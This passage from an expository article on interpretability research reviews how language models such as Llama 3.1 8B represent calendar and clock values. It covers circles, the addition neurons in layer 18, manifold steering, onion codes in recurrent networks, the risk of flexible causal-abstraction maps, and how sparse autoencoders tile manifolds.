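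To locate the addition, Feucht and colleagues trained a search procedure to find small subspaces whose contents they could swap between two prompts with a predictable effect. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. At the last token, just before the neurons of layer 18, swaps of the starting value or the interval worked at least 93% of the time in all three calendar and clock tasks. Just after those neurons, swaps of the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, and swaps of the answer began to work. Plain addition changed similarly at the same layer.

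The researchers then swapped contents between tasks. When they copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February. These swaps succeeded at least 40% of the time in each of the three tasks, and in the months task they were about as reliable as Llama's ordinary answers.

The reverse swap, copying from a month question into an unrelated sum, is more informative. Copying from "six months after August" made Llama output 14 (8 + 6), or sometimes 114. Across all the month questions, Llama output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never output a month. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, led to different numbers. A circle with period 12 could not produce that result, because 3 and 15 fall on the same point.

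The swap also explained some of Llama's errors. It revealed the correct sum in 63% of the questions that Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October". In those cases, Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

Feucht and colleagues also looked for the month and weekday circles directly, using the same kind of probe as Engels and colleagues. At the token for the starting month or day, they found the circle throughout the model. At the last token, where the addition takes place, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. This is weak evidence on its own, because the probe covers only the five directions of greatest variance, and Engels and colleagues had found their answer circle only after removing other information. Together with the swaps, it is good evidence that the sum in layer 18 doesn't depend on the month circle.

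### Twenty-eight neurons that add

The addition itself uses circles. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for Fourier features on plain addition problems, then applied them to the calendar questions. At layer 18, the sums for months, weekdays and hours formed circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

Much of the computation happens in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. The researchers selected them because their output weights point largely into the subspace that holds the sum. The table shows Llama's accuracy when the researchers kept only these neurons in the layer and when they removed only these. For the calendar and clock tasks, the figures cover intervals of up to one cycle.

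| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

Each neuron responds periodically to the sum and writes to the Fourier feature with the same period. The neurons in Llama are gated, so each one computes two values from its input and multiplies them, which gives the products needed to add angles. For questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons compute one value mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the interval. In one neuron with period 5, for instance, the first value is high when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second is high when the interval is 1, 6, 11 and so on.

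The sum comes from groups of neurons rather than any single neuron. When the model computes the time four hours after 18:00, the neurons with period 5 each contribute an arrow in the plane of their Fourier feature, and these arrows add up to one that points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The groups with other periods produce their own remainders in the same way. Two neurons indicate whether the sum is odd or even, and removing only those two moves probability from the correct month to its neighbours.

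Feucht and colleagues also used the probes they had trained on addition to steer the calendar answers. Setting the Fourier features of "four months after March" to the angles for 6 instead of 7 should change the answer from July to June, and on average such changes worked. But they had to enlarge the features tenfold, and the answers to some prompts hardly changed. They infer that these features in layer 18 don't fully control what the later layers do.

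The evidence for weekdays is also less tidy. When the researchers copied a weekday sum into an addition prompt, Llama's output was consistently too high by four, as if Monday were day 5. Steering, however, worked best when they counted Saturday as 0. They call this "messy" and do not claim to understand how Llama numbers the days. Removing the 28 addition neurons still severely impairs Llama's performance on weekday questions, so those neurons are clearly involved.

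### What the month circle still does

Most of the measurements by Engels and colleagues are compatible with this account. They changed the circle at the token for the starting day, in early layers, which changed the answer. But Llama needs the starting day as an input whichever way it adds. A circle can represent the day, and later layers can convert the day to a number and add that number elsewhere. The timing is also compatible with this account. Engels and colleagues placed the computation of the answer in Llama around layers 20 to 25, and Feucht and colleagues found a circle for the answer emerging between layers 22 and 25, after the sum was complete.

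The suggestion that models add with a clock or pizza algorithm on the weekday circle does not hold for Llama 3.1 8B. Calling the circle a "unit of computation" also overstates its role in that model, because the circle represents the input to the addition and later its output. Swapping one value for another could not show whether the model used the shape on which the values lie, as was also the case with the character counts in Haiku.

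Part of the original claim could still be true of other models. Nobody has reported the cross-task swaps for Mistral 7B, and Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that their mechanism exists outside the one model they studied. They tested only questions that count forwards, and they did not work out how Llama turns 14 into February, a last step that might involve the month circle.

### Smooth steering near the output

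If a model uses the order of points on a circle, moving its activations gradually around the circle should change its behaviour gradually. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026).

Researchers averaged a model's layer 28 activations over all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They did this for weekdays, months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. Then they replaced the model's activation with points along the curve and recorded the probability of each possible answer. For comparison, they also moved the activation in a straight line between the same two endpoints, as most steering methods do.

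Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, it tended to jump between non-neighbouring days, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Halfway along the line, unrelated words were sometimes more probable than any day.

To measure how unnatural these outputs were, the researchers collected the probabilities that Llama gives without any intervention and fitted a second curve through them. The distance between an output p and a natural output q is

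−log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

Suppose Llama's natural output for a question puts 90% of the probability on Monday and the rest on Sunday and Tuesday. An output that puts all of it on Monday is 0.05 away, while one that splits it evenly between Monday and Thursday is 0.40 away. For weekdays, the average distance to the nearest natural output was 0.34 when the researchers followed the curve and 0.93 when they followed the straight line. For months, it was 0.36 and 1.09.

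They also worked backwards, choosing a sequence of natural outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths bent in much the same way as the fitted curve, with an R² of 0.77 for weekdays, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The agreement was poorer for ages, with an R² of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line.

The method extends to surfaces. In one experiment, Llama processed a long random walk over a grid of arbitrary words, and its activations formed a curved sheet that matched the grid. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the row, and moving along the other changed the column. The researchers report similar agreement in a small video model that predicts a car's position. But they computed that model's output probabilities from the distances between its activations and points on the fitted curve, so some of the agreement came from the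 calculation itself.

These results show that straight-line steering can pass through activations that the model never normally produces, but they are weaker evidence of how Llama arrives at an answer. At layer 28 of 32, the activation at the last token already holds the answer, so the experiment moves an already computed answer around its circle. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments manipulate outputs directly and that they have not yet tried the method on intermediate steps of a calculation.

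Weekdays are also an odd choice for testing smoothness, since there are only seven of them. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) steered a model along a curve for a continuous quantity, the mean of a distribution, between 300 and 700. Steering in a straight line took the model's predictions far from any distribution of the intended kind, while steering along the curve kept them much closer to one.

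### Seven states arranged in a ring

A smooth curve through the seven weekday points includes positions between them, but a model may not use those positions. In October 2026, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim asked in *Spokes, Not a Ring* whether those positions mean anything. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and drew the weekday curve as Wurgaft and colleagues had.

The first test relies on activation plateaus, which are regions where a small change to the activations has little effect on later layers. Earlier studies, several by Stefan Heimersheim and collaborators, had found that the activations a model normally produces tend to lie in these regions. A small change has a large effect at the boundaries between them. Sensitivity to small changes should therefore be fairly even around the ring if the whole ring represents something, but low at each day and higher in between if only the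 seven days do.

Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They changed the activation at the weekday in layer 2 and measured the effect on layer 28 at the end of the sentence. The sensitivity of layer 28 to these changes dipped at seven points around the ring, one at each day. These regions of low sensitivity extended outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. When they moved the activation around the ring at a constant speed, the model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between.

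The pattern's strength depends on the model and on the direction of the change. For small movements along the ring, sensitivity at points between the days was 3.7 times as high as at the days themselves in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral 7B, and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. For changes in all directions taken together, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. GPT-2 XL therefore shows little sign of spokes. The steps also come partly from the day names being separate words. Excluding those words from the output shrank the effect considerably, although seven peaks remained.

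The smooth steering that Wurgaft and colleagues found depends on where they intervened. Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with the same prompts. The output changed in steps when they moved the activation around the ring at the weekday token in layer 2, but smoothly when they did so at the last token in layer 28. Few layers remain after layer 28 that could push an activation between two days towards one of them.

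### Time of day and uncertainty between days

A second set of tests was for anything that might occupy the gaps between weekdays on the circle. Time of day is an obvious candidate, because late Monday is close to Tuesday. Engels and colleagues had found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early" moved a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next. Gupta and colleagues saw similar shifts in Llama, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation about as far. Llama represents the hour almost entirely outside the plane of the weekdays.

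They then tested whether the small shift affects Llama's predictions. They gave Llama prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and measured which hour it predicted. If the ring recorded time continuously, moving halfway to the next day should change the predicted time by about twelve hours. It changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A step of the same size off the ring, along the direction that separates "late" from "early", made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Llama can therefore respond to a step of this size, but it barely responds to one along the ring.

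This is the most persuasive of their results because it doesn't rely on any theory about plateaus. It also shows how a real pattern in a plot can mislead, since the shifts Engels and colleagues saw were in the right direction but don't seem to affect the time Llama predicts.

The gaps might instead represent uncertainty between two days. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly each one favoured either day. As the two days became equally likely, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring, and at an even split they were 21% to 27% closer to it than when the sentence committed to one day. The activations stayed near the spokes of the two days and didn't fill the space between them. The pattern was similar in five other kinds of wording, except that the spokes of adjacent days were too close together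 to separate cleanly.

Averaging all the activations for an even split would have hidden this. Half of them might lie near one day and half near the other, so their average would fall in the gap between the two days even though no single activation did.

Movement towards the centre also fits Chris Olah's account of a linear feature, in which a longer vector means the feature is more strongly present. Each day would then have its own direction, and the model's confidence in that day would set the vector's length. The seven directions would still form a circle, but the circle would reflect how similar the days are to one another, and the model would not compute by rotating around it.

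In ordinary text, the seven days form separate clusters on the ring once the effect of context is removed. In nearly 50,000 web excerpts that end with the name of a day, activations for the same day were scattered widely enough before this correction to fill the gaps between days. Most of the scatter came from the context, which shifts all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues removed this shift by replacing the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracting the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius.

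Gupta and colleagues caution that they studied a single concept, which has only seven values and so was especially likely to look discrete. They also say it is unclear what causes plateaus and whether low sensitivity reliably identifies the activations that a model normally produces. Their tests used the names of the days, so the results do not show how to interpret the "weekend" activations that Engels and colleagues found between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral. Those activations could be an eighth state, or a sign that some of the space between days has meaning.

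### What counts as using a shape

To show that a model uses a geometric shape, a researcher first has to change the model's position on the shape and see an effect. This effect should be larger than the effect of an equally large change elsewhere. GPT-2's circles would probably fail this test on calendar questions, since the model can't answer them. The time-of-day shifts failed it, although they looked convincing in a plot.

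The change also has to happen where the model carries out the step being tested. When Gupta and colleagues steered Llama's answers to weekday arithmetic, changing the starting day at its own token worked about 70% of the time up to layer 14 but no longer worked by layer 22. Steering at the last token did not work before layer 18. Steering at the starting day's token tests how Llama stores that day, and steering near the end of the model tests how it expresses the answer. Evidence that Llama uses a circle for addition has to come from an effect around layer 18, where the model combines the two inputs. Changing the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 has such an effect, but no one has shown one for the weekday and month circles.

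Even an effect at the right place doesn't show that the curve between the known points matters. To show that, a researcher has to set the activation between two known values and get the intermediate result the concept implies, such as 3 p.m. between noon and 6 p.m. Some ordinary inputs should also produce the same intermediate activation. Weekdays have few natural values in between, so their failure is little evidence about the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where 150 closely spaced values share one curve. Gupta and colleagues suggest colour as a fairer test because it varies continuously, but they leave that experiment to future work.

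## Codes that no fixed set of directions separates

The circles and curves in language models occupy subspaces that researchers can find and edit. Another kind of code has no separate subspace for each value it stores. Csordás and colleagues found the clearest known case in small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of tokens. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a single vector, its hidden state. By the time the network starts repeating the sequence, this vector must encode every token and their order.

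### Marking position by size

Csordás and colleagues studied networks that can use the same direction for a token wherever it occurs in a sequence and mark its position by the length of its vector, instead of reserving separate dimensions for each position. They call this an onion representation because a decoder has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

They also built a toy version, which multiplies the first token's vector by 1, the second's by 0.4, the third's by 0.16 and so on, and adds the results. With two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), there are four sequences of length two:

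| Sequence | Hidden state | First number minus second |
|---|---|---|
| A A | (1.4, 0) | 1.4 |
| A B | (1, 0.4) | 0.6 |
| B A | (0.4, 1) | −0.6 |
| B B | (0, 1.4) | −1.4 |

To decode (1, 0.4), the network takes its dot product with each token's vector. The result is 1 for A and 0.4 for B, so the network outputs A. It then receives A as its next input and subtracts A's vector at full size, which leaves (0, 0.4), so the next output is B. For the sequence A A, the subtraction leaves (0.4, 0), so the network outputs A again. This also works for longer sequences, because the combined weight of all later tokens, 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + …, never exceeds 0.67, which is less than the current token's weight of 1.

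The table also shows why the second token has no subspace. The two numbers in each hidden state add up to 1.4, so all four states lie on one straight line, and a linear probe can use only the position along it. That position is enough to identify the first token, which is A on one side of zero and B on the other. But the second token alternates along the line (A, B, A, B), so no single cut separates the As from the Bs, and a decoder has to identify the first token before it can read the second.

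The code is still partly linear, because the hidden state is a sum of token vectors. But it violates Olah's other requirement, that scaling a feature's vector should change only the feature's intensity. Increasing the length of a token's vector from 0.4 to 1 moves the token from second place to first.

### Which networks use the code

Csordás and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a standard type of recurrent network, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The networks had between 48 and 1,024 hidden units. The smallest repeated 95% of new sequences without a mistake, and the others repeated at least 97%.

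The researchers first tested whether each position had its own subspace. They learned a rotation of the hidden state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. Then they replaced the dimensions for some positions with those from another sequence and checked whether the network repeated the expected mixture of the two sequences. They also ran this test for pairs of neighbouring tokens.

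The third test assumed an onion code. To replace a token at position j, they added the difference between two learned token vectors, scaled for that position:

h′ = h + sⱼ ⊙ (e_new − e_old), with sⱼ = gγʲ + βj + b

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and g, γ, β and b are learned too. In the two-token example, changing A B to A A means adding 0.4 · (A − B), or (0.4, −0.4), to (1, 0.4). The result is (1.4, 0), the code for A A.

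The next table shows how often each intervention produced exactly the intended sequence.

| Hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| One subspace per pair of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion code | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Both linear interventions fail on the two smallest sizes, where the onion intervention mostly works. Networks with 256 or more units have linear subspaces for pairs of tokens, and the largest have them for single positions. The researchers suggest that small networks lack the room for these subspaces. A linear code for thirty tokens in nine positions would need 270 distinguishable directions, while an onion code needs only 30.

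However, the last row shows that the onion intervention also succeeds on the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for every position, so its success alone can't show that a network relies on an onion code. Csordás and colleagues attribute this overlap to the GRU's gates, which control how much of each new token enters the hidden state. In networks of every size, the gates close one after another or gradually over the sequence, and an intervention with a separate scale for each dimension can reproduce either pattern.

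The case for the small networks therefore depends on further evidence, most of it from the 64-unit size. In the 64-unit networks, the gates close gradually and together, which shrinks each new token a little more than the last. When the researchers fixed the two parameters that set how the scale changes with position, accuracy fell to 21%. Probes that had to output the whole sequence at once failed almost completely, at 1% for a linear probe and 4% for one with a hidden layer. A newly trained GRU decoder recovered 98% of sequences when it received its own outputs back as inputs, but only 25% without this feedback, which allows a decoder to remove one token before reading the next.

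Another control shows that the linear method can work on networks of this size. The researchers trained other networks that received no feedback while repeating. With 64 units, these networks still solved the task, and the intervention on pairs of tokens succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 41% for the onion intervention.

Together, these results make a strong case for a nonlinear code, although the network is tiny and the task suits the code unusually well. A network can access the contents of an onion code only in order or in reverse, so the code couldn't serve as a general memory.

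### The search in large transformers

Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could arise in transformers, since a large language model has to fit a huge number of features into a comparatively small residual stream, but they did not test this. A year later, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, wrote that nobody knew of a pretrained large language model that represented a causal variable nonlinearly. Atticus Geiger also helped discover the onion code, so he had no reason to play down such examples. Nobody appears to have reported an onion code in a large transformer since.

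Some papers give a different impression because they use "nonlinear" more broadly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) lists the weekday circles among strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. But Engels and colleagues themselves describe the circles as linear in the sense relevant here, because each lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace.

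Transformers repeatedly rescale their activations, but this does not rule out using size as a code, because rescaling changes an activation's total length and not the proportions within it. In (1, 0.4), for example, A stays 2.5 times as large as B. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that changing the direction of activations and changing their length impair different abilities, even when the changes are equally large. Length therefore affects what these transformers can do, but this does not show that they use an onion code, in which several items share a direction and differ only in size.

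### Features and their combinations

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, makes the most direct recent claim that a language model has a second kind of code. He proposes that the same activations encode both the identities of features and how they combine. For example, "surprise" with "birthday" suggests joy, while "surprise" with "diagnosis" suggests anxiety. On this view, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds the identities but misses the combinations.

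He tested this on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, an open language model, with an SAE of 50,000 features. A second component, a neural factorization machine, received the strengths of the SAE's features and predicted what the SAE had failed to reconstruct. It has a linear part, which adds a fixed contribution for each active feature, and a nonlinear part, which starts from products of pairs of features:

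Σ (vᵢfᵢ) ⊙ (vⱼfⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is a learned vector with 300 entries. When Claflin trained both components together, reconstruction error was 41.3% lower than with the SAE alone.

Most of that gain is not evidence for a nonlinear code. In an earlier version, which trained the two components one after the other, the linear part supplied 95.5% of the correction. That part adds a fixed contribution for each active feature, as an SAE's dictionary does. In the joint version, Claflin measured how far the model's predictions shifted when the reconstruction replaced the real activations. The linear part reduced this shift by 50.9% and the nonlinear part by 8.6%, but the two together reduced it by 51.9%, so the products added about one percentage point to the linear part's reduction.

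Claflin also looked for combinations that affect the model's output. He trained a second SAE inside the factorization machine, which produced 7,500 features, and picked the one that responded most strongly to differences in formality and emotion. Changing this feature affected formal and casual words differently depending on whether they were emotional (p = 0.027). Changing the linear part or a comparison feature had no such effect. This is suggestive, but it is one feature with a modest p-value. The text that activated such features most was mostly words like "that" and punctuation marks.

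Even a large effect from the products wouldn't establish a nonlinear code. "Surprise and birthday together" is a nonlinear function of two features, but a network can give the combination its own direction and add it to the sum like any other feature. The results support the idea that SAEs miss some combinations of features, but provide little evidence about whether the model stores those combinations differently.

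### Matching any network to any algorithm

When linear tools can't find a nonlinear code, it is natural to try more flexible ones. Sutter and colleagues show what goes wrong when these become too flexible.

Causal abstraction is a formal account of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. In one example task, the network sees two pairs of objects and has to answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. One possible algorithm first computes a variable for whether the first pair matches. To look for this variable in the network, a researcher learns an invertible map from activations to new coordinates, some of which are reserved for the variable. The researcher then copies the reserved coordinates from one input's run into another's, maps the result back into an activation, and lets the network finish. The score is the share of cases in which the network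 gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

Researchers usually allow only rotations as maps, which assumes that the variable has a flat subspace. Sutter and colleagues proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if an endless one, as strings of text do.
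- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each activation identifies its input. The map can arrange the coordinates so that every swap produces an identifiable combination, then convert that combination into an activation that gives the required answer. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to produce the output. The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. The researchers prove that, ignoring rounding, the second assumption almost always holds for transformers with random weights, but they acknowledge that the third can fail.

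The experiments also covered networks that can't do the task, which the theorem does not. On the matching task, a flexible map scored over 80% with a small network whose weights were still random. In the trained network, rotations scored much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which seemed to show where the variable was, but this difference disappeared with flexible maps.

The second task used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm used the order of the names as its variable. Flexible maps matched this algorithm almost perfectly to models of every size, even before the models were trained. The 410-million-parameter model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map had a near-perfect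 score throughout. The results did not fit the theorem in every case, since one algorithm for the matching task scored only about 50% even with flexible maps. The researchers think those maps were too small.

The nonlinear representation dilemma is that researchers may miss a nonlinear code if they allow only linear maps, but will find whatever code they look for if they allow every map.

### Limits on the map

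The simplest reply is to restrict the map. Rotations gave more sensible results on the Pythia models, since their scores rose roughly as the model learned the task. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) instead allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. But allowing only linear maps assumes that the code is linear, which is the claim being tested. Sutter and colleagues lean towards a linear reading of their Pythia results but say they can't justify it formally.

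Linear maps can also give misleading results, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. Suppose one number in an activation, g, is −1 after "the man" and 1 after "the woman", and has no effect on the verb. Another number, n, determines the verb, which is "is" when n is negative and "are" when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for each. The same activations can be described with the coordinates u = g and v = n − g. For "the man", u is −1 and v is 0. Replacing u with 1, its value for "the woman", while keeping v = 0 gives n = v + u = 1, and the network outputs "are". Gender then seems to control whether the verb is plural, although the network contains no such rule.

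Sutter and colleagues produced this false result in a Pythia model with one billion parameters, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They also found a less obvious case in Llama 3.1 8B. In 27 + 64, the units add up to 11, so a 1 carries over to the tens. Their map seemed to find a variable for this carry in layer 20, and switching it off tended to turn 91 into 81. But when they removed the two dimensions involved, Llama still got 98.8% of sums right, down from 99.1%. Llama doesn't seem to need those dimensions to carry, though this isn't conclusive because a model can sometimes compensate for a missing part. By contrast, Llama adds far worse without the 28 addition neurons in layer 18.

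### Generalisation and other tests

The other main reply is to test whether the map works beyond the data that produced it. In the Pythia experiments, a map trained on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with different names. A map that had found how the model represents name order should have worked on both. Geiger and colleagues also recommend deciding which maps to admit by generalisation and prediction. The test has to use new kinds of input, because the flexible maps worked well on unseen sentences that used familiar names, even on untrained models.

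A high score on swaps is therefore necessary but far from sufficient evidence for a nonlinear code. A researcher should specify the form of the code in advance and limit how much the map itself can compute. The onion intervention does this fairly well. For 64 units it has about 2,200 learned parameters, and a single formula sets the scale at every position. Linear methods should fail on the network in question but succeed on a similar one, as they did for the GRUs without feedback. The proposed map should also fail on networks that can't perform the task, and work on inputs unlike its training data. Csordás and colleagues tested new sequences but not new tokens, which their intervention can't handle because it learns a separate vector for each token.

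Evidence that doesn't depend on a trained map is especially valuable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under every matching intervention without revealing where the network represents each variable. For the onion code, the gates provide some of this evidence, because the researchers could watch them close and shrink each successive token without fitting anything. In a transformer, the equivalent would be to find the attention heads or neurons that store later items at smaller sizes, find the ones that subtract each item after use, and show that disabling either group stops the model from tracking its position in the sequence.

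## What sparse autoencoders do with a manifold

Dictionaries of linear directions helped researchers find both the weekday circle and Haiku's character-count curve. In each case, several directions covered one curve, each active on a different part of it. This pattern, called tiling, lets an SAE represent a manifold accurately even though no single dictionary entry captures the whole shape. Tiling may also use up directions that could have represented rarer features.

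### Why many directions cost less than two axes

An SAE can't give a direction a negative strength, so covering two axes takes four directions: right, left, up and down. These can exactly rebuild every point on a circle of radius 1. The point halfway between right and up, (0.71, 0.71), needs both at strength 0.71. The L1 penalty, a common way to enforce sparsity, grows with the sum of the strengths, which is 1.41 here. A fifth direction pointing at (0.71, 0.71) would rebuild the same point at strength 1. No set of directions of length 1 can rebuild it with a smaller sum, because a sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths.

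The table shows the best possible results for directions spaced evenly around the circle. The middle column gives the average total strength needed to rebuild points exactly. The last column gives the share of the variance lost if only the nearest direction may be active.

| Directions on the circle | Total strength, exact rebuilding | Variance lost with one active direction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 18% |
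| 8 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.6% |

More directions therefore help whether the penalty applies to total activation strength or to the number of active directions. The training objective does not penalize the number of directions the dictionary uses for one concept, so it can add more without a penalty while it has room.

Trained SAEs behave this way on toy data. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. As the number of directions rose from 4 to 8 to 24, the SAEs divided the circle into shorter stretches. The gains were small, as the table suggests, but the loss kept falling until the SAEs used dozens of directions for the circle.

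### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. The tidiest is compact capture, in which a small, fixed group of directions rebuilds every point. If the manifold M lies in a flat subspace of k dimensions, capture at precision ε requires a group S of at most k directions such that

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)Dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every x on M, summed over i in S

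Here Dᵢ is a dictionary direction and zᵢ(x) is its strength for the point x. Under this definition, a circle needs two directions and a sphere needs three. The strengths act as coordinates that change smoothly as the point moves along the manifold.

Shattering is the opposite case, in which each direction covers its own patch and different points activate almost entirely different directions. In dilution, several directions are active at every point and the active set changes gradually along the manifold, but no group of k or fewer directions accounts for the whole shape. Both shattering and dilution are forms of tiling.

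A theorem by Bhalla and colleagues states when capture is possible. Suppose that k directions in the dictionary span exactly the manifold's subspace. Suppose also that the dictionary is incoherent, meaning that no two of its directions are too nearly parallel:

|Dᵢ · Dⱼ| ≤ μ < 1/(2k − 1) for all i ≠ j

If the SAE rebuilds the manifold with error at most λ, an idealised decoder with the same dictionary captures the manifold with error proportional to λ. For a circle, μ must be below 1/3, so any two directions must be at least about 70 degrees apart. For a curve in six dimensions, like Haiku's character count, the minimum angle is about 85 degrees.

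These conditions rule out tiling. If twenty-four directions are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours are only 15 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.97. Even the four-direction solution violates the condition, because right and left have a dot product of −1. The idealised decoder allows negative strengths, so it doesn't need such pairs. It also picks directions one at a time to match whatever remains unexplained, whereas a real SAE computes all its strengths in a single step. The theorem shows that a good dictionary could support capture, but not that training will produce one.

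### A test with known manifolds

To see what training does produce, Bhalla and colleagues built data from manifolds they chose. They placed 48 shapes in a 128-dimensional space, with six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. Each shape had its own randomly oriented subspace, and each data point was a sum of points from four randomly chosen shapes. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 directions on two million of these sums. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest directions for each input and sets the rest to zero.

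The researchers knew what each shape had contributed to a sum, so they could measure how much of that contribution a few directions explained. In the case of a circle, for example, they picked the two most useful directions, kept the SAE's strengths for them, and compared the result with the true points on the circle.

Capture was best with about four active directions per input and got worse with fewer or more. With too few, the SAE shared directions broadly and split each shape across unrelated groups. With too many, redundant directions were active at every point, which is called dilution. The labels are not entirely settled. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, places dilution between shattering and capture, but in the benchmark dilution occurs when too many directions are active.

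The optimum of four active directions is surprisingly low. The shapes need 2.6 dimensions on average, so an SAE should need about ten active directions to fully capture a sum of four shapes. The benchmark is also less crowded than a language model. All 48 subspaces together need 126 dimensions, just under the 128 available, so they overlap only because their orientations are random. The test is therefore good evidence that the number of active directions affects how an SAE represents a manifold, but weak evidence about the best number for a real model.

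### Real dictionaries on Llama

Bhalla and colleagues also trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 directions per SAE. To obtain manifolds, they used prompts that varied mainly in one concept, such as "They are 40 years old" with different ages. Other prompts varied the temperature, colour, date or political bias.

None of the SAE types achieved compact capture. On average, the variance explained kept rising as the researchers added directions, and it levelled off only when the number of directions was well above the manifold's dimension. Individual directions covered limited regions of a manifold. For example, one direction, labelled "Cold weather and its effects" in Goodfire's summary, was active at one end of the temperature curve, and another, for extreme heat, at the other end.

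Some tiles covered several separate stretches. On the curve of years, most SAEs learned some directions for the decade and others for the last digit, which became active every ten years. A researcher who looked at only one last-digit direction might mistake it for a numeral detector and miss its place on the curve.

The type of SAE also affected where the boundaries fell. TopK SAEs divided the space around the weekday circle by angle, while those with an L1 penalty divided it with straight cuts. This agrees with *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), which argues that each SAE design makes assumptions about the shape of concepts and can miss concepts that don't fit them. Some of the boundaries in a dictionary therefore come from the SAE's design rather than from the model.

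### Preserved but scattered

Bhalla and colleagues argue that SAEs do not necessarily fail on manifolds, because an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, whatever its individual directions look like. If every reconstructed activation is within ε of the original, the distance between any two of them changes by at most 2ε, so activations that lie on a circle stay close to a circle after reconstruction.

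Their comparison of dictionaries supports this. Individual directions matched poorly across SAEs, but the SAEs' encodings of points on one manifold were closely aligned.

The reply depends on the SAE reconstructing the manifold accurately, which high overall explained variance doesn't guarantee. Most of the SAEs in the main analysis explained between 85% and 89% of the variance in Llama's activations. If a manifold accounts for only a small part of the variance, it could lie largely in the 11% to 15% that these SAEs left unexplained.

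Scattering a manifold across several directions also causes practical problems, even when the geometry is preserved. Suppose eight directions tile a circle and the current point is at 0 degrees, where one direction is active at strength 1. Raising the direction at 90 degrees to strength 1 moves the point to (1, 1), which is at 45 degrees and well outside the circle. Reaching 90 degrees also requires switching the original direction off. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is one reason steering with single SAE directions is often unreliable. Automatic labelling has a similar problem, since each label describes only a fragment of the manifold.

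SAEs therefore fail at making manifolds visible more than at representing them. The remaining task is to find out which directions belong together.

### Grouping directions by when they are active

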